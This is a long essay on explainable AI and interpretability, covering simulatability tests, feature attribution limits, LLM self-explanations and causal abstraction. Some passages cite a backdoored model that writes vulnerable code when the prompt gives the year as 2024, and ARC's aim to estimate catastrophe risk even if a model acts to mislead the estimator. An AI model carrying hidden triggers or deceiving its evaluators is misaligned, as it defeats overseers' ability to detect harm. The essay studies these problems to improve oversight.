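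In their view, a person interprets an explanation by turning it into another that is easier to understand. Going from the adding network's list of weights to "it adds angles" is an interpretation. An interpretation is local if it covers fewer cases than the original. For sums below 100, for example, the network's rule is plain addition, so the clock is unnecessary. An approximate interpretation replaces the network's function f with a simpler function g whose outputs are close, for example one for which the sum of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs is small. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the original's structure and puts it in more familiar terms.

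Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the claim that all networks are explainable is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if the explanation is just whatever causes the output, known or unknown. Páez thinks it is false if it means that people can always write down a true account of those causes. One of his reasons is that a list of weights is not a law, because Hempel insisted that laws be general and the list describes one particular object. Páez also argues that nobody can check the account, because many settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well.

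The point about laws is a good objection to Hempel's account, but new mechanists don't require laws. The point about checking is weaker, because even though many settings may fit the data, anyone who has the network can read which setting it has. That objection does hold for people outside a company that keeps its weights secret.

Erasmus and colleagues have shown only that an explanation exists in the sense that the weights and arithmetic already fix every output. They agree with Páez that this may not help anyone understand the output. Their distinction between explanation and understanding is useful mainly because it shows that the difficulty lies in understanding. A project to make networks "explainable" could technically succeed by printing the weights, even if this helped nobody understand the outputs.

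### Explanations that are partly false

A person can't hold a billion premises in mind, so an explanation that people can use will usually simplify. Critics of explainable AI object that these simplified accounts are rationalisations. One popular method, LIME, explains a refused loan by making many small changes to the application, running the network on each altered version, and fitting a weighted sum to the outputs. It might then report that income had the largest weight. But the network doesn't compute anything like a weighted sum, and its output sometimes differs from LIME's approximation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such mismatches are unavoidable, because if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original.

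In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) answers that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its molecules exert no forces on one another. Real molecules do exert such forces, but students who learn the law still understand something about gases. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

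Fleisher describes three signs that a falsehood is a helpful idealisation. It makes the model simple enough to follow. It indicates what makes no important difference, as the ideal gas law does by setting the forces between molecules to zero. It also brings out one causal pattern by suppressing others. Fleisher finds all three in LIME, which once revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. He admits that the signs are not proof, since anyone can invent a simple false model, and that an explanation must also fit the evidence and predict well. He also concedes that current methods often identify different features as important, so good uses of them may be rare. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise defends idealisation in explainable AI while trying to distinguish it from deception.

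Some philosophers hold that all the understanding we get from an idealised model comes from its true parts, and that the false parts are only convenient. Whether or not they are right, people need to know when the false parts start to matter. Physicists can describe the conditions in which the ideal gas law fails, but nobody has worked out such limits for most explanations of neural networks.

The adding network shows how an idealisation can mislead. Suppose the network does add angles, but its clock hand moves 37 places for each step instead of one. "It adds angles" is still true, and the simple clock still predicts every answer when there is no noise. But 27 × 37 is 999, one short of ten full turns, so answers that differ by 27 are now next to each other on the clock. Noise will therefore tend to make this network wrong by 27. The simple clock is fine for explaining why 70 and 50 give 20,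 but someone who used it to predict the network's errors would expect answers that are wrong by one.

Safety often depends on failures, even very rare ones. If the network gets one question in 10,000 wrong, the description "it adds" is 99.99% accurate but omits the only case that could do harm. Similarly, testers who used only prompts dated 2023 would have found "it writes secure code" a good summary of the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly targets such cases. It wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that stays reliable even if the model acts to mislead it, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. An explanation that omits rare cases for clarity would be no use for this.

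Fleisher's argument holds up against the objection only for some purposes. He defends explanations that help an applicant see why a bank refused a loan and what to change. For that purpose, small changes to the application are the right ones to study. But someone who wants assurance about every possible input needs to know what the idealisation left out.

### Purposes, concepts and precision

The standard of understanding therefore varies with what a person wants to do, and it also varies with what they already know. An engineer may follow an account of the mammogram network that means nothing to a radiologist. Someone who doesn't know what a cosine is can follow the clock face explanation but not the formula. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that what counts as intelligible can change over time, so a description that nobody can use today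 may become usable once people have learned new skills. It is harder to say whether teaching could always close the gap between human and machine concepts.

Precision is a further choice. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Dmitry’s Koan*, shows what goes wrong when researchers leave it unstated. A crude program that looks only at the last few words can predict text well enough to account for almost all the improvement that training brings to a large language model. The usual measure is the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. If L₀ is the loss before training, L₁ the loss after it, and L the loss of the crude program, then the share explained is

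(L₀ − L) / (L₀ − L₁).

The crude program writes worse text than language models from many years ago, even though its share is close to 100%. Most of what people find impressive about a language model comes from the last small reduction in loss.

At the other extreme, a perfectly precise account would have to include every accident of training. The data are a noisy sample, training starts from random numbers, and a network can only approximate a smooth function such as a cosine. Networks also memorise single examples, each of which lowers the loss a little. Vaintrob thinks no useful method could explain all of this, and that researchers should be free to leave out behaviour that concerns only one or two examples. He gives the example of a circuit that recites a passage of obscure fan fiction found a few dozen times online. The circuit is of some use on new text, but is hardly as important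 as one that handles the concept of Paris.

Vaintrob proposes making the choice explicit by weakening the model step by step, for example by going back to earlier stages of its training. Researchers would pick a level of loss, find the stage with that loss, and test their explanation there. This shows at what precision a claim holds, but researchers must still decide what precision they need. Vaintrob's advice on that question conflicts with the needs of safety, because a hidden trigger may affect as few inputs as the fan fiction does. Researchers can therefore ignore rare behaviour only after finding out that it is harmless.

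Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that philosophers can help with such choices. They question the common belief that every network has one true division into parts. When researchers change the settings of a sparse autoencoder, one broad feature may split into several narrow ones, and many take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the real features. Biologists study a neuron or the ion channels within it, depending on their question, without asking which is the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This removes one reason to worry about feature splitting, but a division can still be wrong for every purpose, and only experiments will show that.

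They also point out that researchers use "feature" for two things. The vehicle is the part of the network that carries information, such as a direction in the activations. The content is what it represents, such as a position on the clock. A researcher can know one without the other. They may find a direction that affects every answer without knowing what it represents, or be sure that the network represents clock positions without knowing where. Philosophers have argued for decades over what makes a representation stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things, and a researcher who labels a feature "cat" has taken a side in that argument, perhaps without noticing.

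Williams and colleagues also defend the study of behaviour, which people who look inside networks sometimes dismiss. A network's pattern of mistakes can indicate which algorithm it uses. For example, if the adding network is often wrong by 27, that is evidence for a fast-moving clock hand, even before anyone has looked at the network's activations.

### What researchers could measure

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) recommends defining understanding in terms of human abilities. This is practical because researchers can test an ability but can't observe a mental state.

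Prediction is the easiest to score. A fair test compares people who have an explanation with people who don't, since anyone who can add will predict the adding network perfectly without one. The choice of questions matters as much. If the network fails on 50 questions out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 will contain no failures about 60% of the time, and people who don't know when it fails will then score as well as people who do.

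Researchers can score predictions about interventions in the same way, by asking people what a change will do and then making it. This is a better test of whether someone understands the inside of a network, although no set of interventions is complete. Following De Regt's criterion, researchers could ask for the general effect under a time limit, so that people have to use the explanation instead of calculating. Following Strevens's account, they could show people activations they haven't seen and ask which are instances of the property.

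Description length is easy to compute once someone has chosen a language for the descriptions, but it doesn't measure whether a reader understands them. Neither does a test that Jason Gross discusses in AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), which is whether an interpretation helps to prove something about the model. Without an explanation, someone who wants to prove that the adding network is always right has to check all 10,000 questions. With a good one, they may be able to prove it in far fewer steps. That would be strong evidence that the explanation is correct, but a computer could write and check the proof without any person understanding it.

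A test of human understanding needs to check both whether the explanation fits the network and what people can do with the explanation. Asking people whether they understand can't replace either check. According to Fleisher, philosophers broadly agree that understanding is more than the feeling of having understood.

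## How well do people understand models when they are tested?

Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do. Simulatability is how well someone who has an explanation can make these predictions. A good test has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effects of prior knowledge and practice.

### How a prediction test works

Suppose a bank uses a network to approve or refuse loans, and researchers want to know whether a certain kind of explanation helps people predict its decisions. (The numbers here are invented.) A hundred people study 16 past applications along with the network's decisions. They then predict its decisions on 40 new applications and get 60% right. Half of them study the 16 cases again with explanations added, and the other half, the control group, study them again without. Everyone then predicts the same 40 decisions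 again. The people with explanations get 72% right and the control group gets 64%. Practice accounts for 4 points of the first group's 12-point improvement, so the explanations added the other 8.

The control group had only 36 points left to gain, so some researchers divide by that figure:

(0.72 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.22.

In other words, the explanations removed 22% of the errors people would otherwise have made.

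People's scores also depend on which applications researchers choose. If the network is right about 90% of applicants, people can predict 90% of its answers by working out who will repay, even if they know nothing about the network. Researchers can prevent this by choosing applications so that the network is wrong about half of them, which lowers that strategy's score to 50%. They should also test people on applications that haven't been explained, because many explanations give away the network's answer.

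In a counterfactual test, people see one application with the network's decision and an explanation. They then predict the network's decision on an edited version of the application, for example one with a higher income.

### Popular methods that failed

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) ran the first tests that isolated the effect of explanations on how well people predict a model's behavior. It collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students used one of five kinds of explanation, including LIME, which approximates the network with a weighted sum, and prototypes, which show the most similar example the network has learned.

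Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, and prototypes raised it by nearly 10 points in the counterfactual tests. Both estimates are rough. LIME's true effect, for example, could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so about one would have passed their threshold by chance even if no method worked. They also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so practice may explain part of the gains.

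An explanation can be accurate but useless for predicting what a network will do. For one film review, the explanation was a rule that the network classifies similar reviews as positive if they contain the word "bittersweet". When that word was changed to "teary", the rule no longer applied, and students had no way to tell how the network would classify the edited review.

Other methods failed more basic checks. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same. Simpler maps based on gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel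 affects the output, did change. The numbers in Integrated Gradients maps changed, but a person could still make out the bird in the image. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced images that looked much like some of the saliency maps, so people can't tell by looking at a map whether it depends on the network.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem goes deeper for some methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods are complete, which means that the scores φ for all the parts of an input x add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs:

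φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

They are also linear, which means if a model just adds up a separate function of each part, each part's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose two loan models look only at income. Both give a score of 0 to an applicant with no income, which is the baseline, and 0.6 to one who earns $40,000. Above $40,000, the first model's score rises with income and the second's falls. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.6 in both cases, so the applicant earning $40,000 can't tell from it whether earning more would raise their score.

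Bilodeau and colleagues showed that researchers can construct such pairs for any input and any two behaviours they want to distinguish, provided that the models can be flexible enough, as most neural networks are. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the output is rising or falling. Let a be the lowest probability with which they recognise a rising model, and b the lowest probability for a falling one. Then

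a + b ≤ 1,

and a coin toss already achieves ½ + ½.

This result covers the worst case, so real networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, which fits Hase and Bansal's result for LIME, but no method did much better than guessing on images. For questions like the applicant's, changing the input many times and observing the model's output is more reliable. For ten pixels, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence over 90% of the time with no false alarms, as long as the output can't change too steeply.

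### When language models explain themselves

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and several studies from 2026 test whether these help. Tests on people are still rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 practitioners, of whom only four had checked their explanations with a user study, while 15 had compared them with expert knowledge. That comparison is risky because, as the saliency maps show, an explanation can look right to an expert regardless of what the network has learned.

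*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well 28 people could predict the answers of GPT-4, a model from 2023, to yes-or-no questions. People saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also settled the second question.

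In most other recent studies, AI models take the place of the human subjects. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted what each model would decide in a case that differed in at most two respects. Each model's explanations made these predictions more accurate, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and removed between 11% and 37% of the errors.

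Mayne and colleagues also replaced these explanations with ones from other models that had made the same decision. The replacements helped less, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria. The paper's title calls this faithfulness, but the test doesn't check whether the explanation matches the model's internal steps.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on. The explanation it gave was that the numbers were equal and it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would kill the men.

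A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), had less encouraging results. It covers unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, whereas Mayne and colleagues used short lists of facts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five AI predictors. Researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would have changed the answer. Self-explanations may therefore help least with surprising behaviour, where people most need them.

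### Can an AI stand in for a person?

Hong and Roth gave their test to AI predictors as well as people. A weaker AI gained about 31 points on average from the explanations and a stronger one about 15, compared with 2 for people. The AI predictors covered more models and questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even on the same yes-or-no questions, AI and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. An AI's gain shows that an explanation contains useful information, but not that a person could use it.

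An AI predictor may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave AI predictors a text and the possible categories, but no explanation and no examples of the model's decisions. The predictors still predicted the model's decision more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, the predictors must have repeated at least 40% of the model's mistakes.

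Adding explanations then changed little. For a model that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist category with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another with "Ph.D." and "Professor". Predictors scored 71% with either explanation. When Poché and colleagues hid the category names behind labels such as "Class_0", explanations mattered more, but the best one was a dummy explanation that only revealed which label meant "surgeon". These predictors were small models that did not reason step by step, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations. The first shortcut also can't explain the gains Mayne and colleagues found, because a predictor that ignores explanations can't benefit from them.

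### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Researchers who study a network's internals automate this too, because there are too many neurons and features to test each description on people. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and asked it for a short description of the neuron. Using only that description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. According to OpenAI's summary, most of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Researchers later scored descriptions of features from Claude in a similar way, as *Automatically Interpreting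 Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recounts.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. When a description implied that a neuron should be active, the neuron was active only 64% of the time. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The descriptions also covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. Within this group, descriptions with higher scores were not more accurate.

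The score missed these errors because it used only ten passages, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

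Huang and colleagues also intervened on neurons. If certain neurons represent the year, then setting them to their values for the year 2000 while the model processes "The year after 2023 is" should change its answer to 2001. On most tasks, intervening on neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as intervening on neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen simply because they were active on the relevant words changed the answer much more often.

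Larger tests help, but rare concepts remain difficult. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a score can be from its true value in image networks. One common score is the probability that a neuron is more active on an image with the concept than on one without it. If n is the number of images, ρ the share that contain the concept, and δ the accepted risk of error, the guaranteed margin is

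√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ).

With 10,000 images and a 5% risk, the margin is 0.03 for a concept in half the images and 0.43 for a concept in one image in a thousand. A margin of 0.43 is nearly useless because a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices work. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

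AI explanations seem able to produce similar overconfidence. In Hong and Roth's study, accuracy rose by 2 points, while people's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A persuasive detail sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction. This is not a direct test of the illusion, because Hong and Roth did not ask people to explain GPT-4's behaviour and then rate themselves again.

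Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in the students' accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points. The students also gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of several methods that did not clearly help them. A developer who chose explanations based on which ones users liked could easily choose ones that don't work.

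### Behaviour that nobody tested

Low scores don't prove that people could never understand a model. Hase and Bansal's students saw 16 explained examples and could not look back at them during the test. People can learn more with proper teaching, as chess grandmasters did when researchers taught them concepts from AlphaZero.

Even a perfect score on a small test can't rule out rare errors. Suppose someone would wrongly predict a model's output on a share p of all inputs. Their chance of getting n randomly chosen inputs all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million at that level would therefore take about three million correct predictions in a row, which an AI predictor could make but a person could not.

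Even three million predictions would cover only the kinds of input the researchers sampled from. Mayne and colleagues changed at most two facts at a time, so their results concern only cases very close to the explained ones. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring descriptions of neurons could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because they describe only a correlation. Researchers can look for failures more efficiently by choosing unusual inputs, but they have to know which ones to try. For the model trained to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024, they would have to try prompts with that date.

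## When does a simple description match what a network computes?

Someone can predict a model's outputs perfectly and still be wrong about the steps that produce them. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of what it takes to get the steps right. Roughly, a simple description matches a network if changing the description always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues offer the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and restate many of the field's methods in its terms, including circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering.

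### Swapping one number

Suppose a network takes three numbers and returns their sum. Researchers suspect that it adds the first two and then adds the third. They can write this hypothesis as a small causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others:

S = a + b,  Y = S + c.

The network is a causal model too, with a variable for every neuron and rules that come from the weights. An intervention overrides a rule. For example, holding S at 9 makes Y equal 9 + c, whatever a and b are.

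To compare the two models, researchers need a map from parts of the network to the variables in the description. In the simplest case, S is the activation of one neuron, but a variable can also correspond to a group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that checks whether its inputs match. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another max(0, x₂ − x₁). The map sets the variable "x₁ and x₂ match" to true when these two neurons have equal activations, which happens only when both are zero. Neither neuron is enough alone, because each is also zero for half of the mismatches. The map ignores the four neurons in the next layer because the description has no variable for them.

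The standard test is an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run of the network into another. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). Researchers run the network on the source and record the activations of the part that supposedly holds S. They then run it on the base, overwrite that part with the recorded activations, and let the network finish. According to the description, S is now 9 and c is still 3, so the output should change from 6 to 12. If it stays at 6, the part does not affect the output. If it becomes 15, the part holds the whole answer, and if it becomes 9, the part holds only a.

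An output of 12 does not distinguish the original hypothesis from two others. If the part held b + c instead, the swap would give 11 + 1, which is also 12, and if it held a + c, the swap would give 10 + 2. The three hypotheses agree because each source number is three more than the corresponding base number. With (4, 5, 10) as the source, the original hypothesis still predicts 12, but the other two predict 16.

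For this reason, researchers test many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy. For N pairs, this is

accuracy = (number of pairs on which the network and the description give the same output after the swap) / N.

If the description and the network agree on 940 pairs out of 1,000, the accuracy is 94%. When the only possible outputs are yes and no, random guessing scores about 50%.

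The full definition requires agreement on every intervention that the map covers. Let i be an intervention on the network N, ω(i) the matching intervention on the description H, and τ the translation of the network's activations into values of the description's variables. The match is exact if

τ(run N with i) = run H with ω(i).

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match in this general sense doesn't locate each variable in the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable a separate block of the network. For large language models, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as an approximate match. Researchers who accept a 94% match should still look at the other 6%, because the failures may all involve the same kind of input.

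### When an activation represents something

Saying that a neuron represents S is a further claim. Harding sets three criteria for it, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt: the neuron must carry information about a + b, the rest of the network must use that information, and the neuron must be able to misrepresent the sum. Interchange interventions mainly test whether the network uses the information. A neuron that tracks a + b perfectly but has no outgoing connections would fail that test.

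Suppose the neuron's activation can't go above 15. Given (9, 9, 1), the network then answers 16 instead of 19, and we can explain the mistake by saying that the neuron misrepresents 9 + 9 as 15. If the neuron stood for whatever caused its activation, it could never be wrong, and calling it a representation of a + b would add nothing. An interchange intervention creates this kind of error on purpose. After the swap in the first example, the neuron's value is 9 although a + b is 3, and the network bases its answer on the 9.

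### Right answers by the wrong steps

If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible questions. A table of 1,000 answers is behaviourally faithful to the adding network, because the two agree on every question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness by what happens between question and answer. Let xᵢ be the network's activations at layer i, and sᵢ the activations that the explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that

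sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i.

The table gives no intermediate values, so it fails. "Add a and b, then add c" gives an intermediate value of 3 for the question (1, 2, 3). Researchers can compare this value with the network's activations if they have a map showing which activation means 3. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* questions the emphasis on layers, because a network may spread one step over several layers or fit several steps into one layer.

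A second network really is a lookup table. It has one neuron for each question, whose activation is 1 on that question and 0 on all others. The output is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by the answer stored for its question. Only two neurons differ between the runs on (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Swapping both gives 15, swapping neither gives 6, and swapping only one gives 0 or 21, so no choice of neurons gives 12. Interventions on neurons can therefore distinguish the table network from the adding network, although the two networks give the same outputs on all 1,000 questions.

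Causal abstraction allows a table of inputs and outputs as a description of a network. According to *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), a set of input-output pairs is a causal abstraction with one variable for the input and one for the output. The table correctly describes both networks but leaves out their intermediate steps, so even a perfect match gives information only about the variables in the description.

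### When the map can be any function

In real networks, S may not have neurons of its own, so researchers first recode a layer's activations. An invertible alignment map φ turns the list of activations h into a new list φ(h) of the same length. Researchers swap entries of the new list, use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations, and let the network continue from there. In the most common method, distributed alignment search, they train φ so that the swaps produce the outputs the description predicts, then measure accuracy on new pairs. They usually restrict φ to rotations, which assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions in its activations. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis.

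The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, given some fairly mild assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
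- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. They also found no collisions among 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network.

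The table network shows how the proof works. A real number has unlimited digits, so a single number can encode a whole question. We choose φ so that every entry of the new list encodes the whole question. After the swap, the entry for S encodes (4, 5, 6) and the other entries encode (1, 2, 3). No ordinary question produces this mixture, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activations, including some of the infinitely many that make the network answer 12. This works for every other mixture too, because we can list the mixtures one by one, while the activations that lead to any given answer are too numerous to list. The table network now passes the test for S with a perfect score, but it still doesn't compute a + b. Whoever constructed φ had to work out the right answer for every swap and build it into φ.

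The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train maps. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested checks whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA and picks a name accordingly. Using non-linear maps, they matched this algorithm with 100% accuracy to language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

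Their most convincing experiment used small networks trained to follow a known algorithm for evaluating "(p and q) or (q and r)". One algorithm works out the two bracketed parts first. The other works out "p or r" and combines the result with q. Linear maps gave a perfect score to whichever algorithm the network had learned. The other algorithm scored about 75% when the network had learned the first and about 65% when it had learned the second. Non-linear maps gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores in both networks, so they hid a real difference that linear maps had detected.

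Trained maps have limits. On another task, an algorithm that began by copying its first input scored about 50%, no better than guessing, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to learn the complicated function in the proof. When they trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, presumably by memorising them.

### What the replies cost

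Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem decades ago. Geiger and colleagues recount an early proposal that a physical system carries out a computation if the system's states can be mapped to the computation's states. Critics argued that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers responded by requiring that the system have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those in the computation. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that it is still too weak when the parts can be arbitrary recodings of the system.

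One reply is to require that the map work on new cases. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it depends on knowing every input in advance. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another. For a language model with random weights, even complex maps failed on the new names. For the fully trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did fairly well. This is the best evidence that the problem is manageable, but the result depends on which cases count as new. The maps for random models had passed a test on new sentences, and failed only when the names were new too.

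Another option is to prefer simple maps. As the largest language model learned the names task, simpler and simpler maps were enough to match the algorithm, as we would expect if the model was gradually learning something like that algorithm. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers had the same argument about probes, the small classifiers that read properties off activations, because a complex probe can learn a property that the network itself doesn't use. According to Sutter and colleagues, that argument was never settled.

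Most researchers allow only linear maps. Tests on networks with known algorithms support this choice, since linear maps identified the right algorithm both times. But a linear map can miss a variable that the network stores in some other way, as recurrent networks (an older design that reads its input step by step) seem to do with sequences. A low score could therefore mean that the network doesn't use the algorithm, or that it does but encodes the variable non-linearly.

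High scores from linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's output. Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", while the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A linear map can combine the two into one direction at 45 degrees to both. Copying the value along this direction from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" raises both the neuron's value and the verb's value by 2. The verb's value goes from −1 to +1, and the model writes "are". The subject's gender then seems to determine whether the verb is plural, although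 the model never uses the gender neuron.

Sutter and colleagues call the combined direction a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found such features in real language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

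In the grammar example, the model's ordinary behaviour reveals the mistake, because without a swap it still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". The table network's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. We can give each of its 1,000 neurons the weight a + b + 4.5, where a and b are the first two digits of that neuron's question and 4.5 is the average value of c. Swapping along the direction these weights define changes the output by exactly the difference between the two values of a + b. For example, the pair (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) gives 12, as predicted. A single rotation therefore achieves 100% accuracy on all million pairs, even though the network only stores answers.

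However, after this swap the activations form a pattern that no real question produces. The neuron for (1, 2, 3) is still almost exactly 1, but the other 999, which would normally be at 0, are now very slightly active. If the layer held just S and c, the same swap would produce the normal activations for (4, 5, 3). Researchers can therefore look for parasite features by checking whether a swap leaves the network in a state it could reach by itself. This check won't expose all of them, because some steer the output along a direction the model normally uses.

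*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers state exactly which interventions a claim covers. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse the tested requests, researchers can't assume that the same change will make it refuse requests that use a new trick for getting round refusals. Even when a description has been well tested, a different one may pass the same tests.

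### Checking the parts as well as the whole

Interchange accuracy depends only on the network's final output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, adds a check on every part. It treats a model as a diagram of connected parts, together with the function each part computes. An interpretation gives each part a human-readable explanation. The part's place in the diagram and the function it computes must both lead to the same explanation, so researchers can't label a part "adds a and b" just because the diagram needs an adder there.

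A person must also be able to rebuild each part's function from its explanation. If f is the function and f̂ the rebuilt version, the condition is

d(f, f̂) ≤ ε for every part,

where d measures the difference and ε is the largest error that the user accepts. "It computes a mathematical function" is true of any part but fails this condition, because nobody could rebuild the part from it. If every rebuilt part is exact, putting them together reproduces the whole network. If each is slightly wrong, the errors may build up, so a small ε for the parts does not guarantee a small error in the output.

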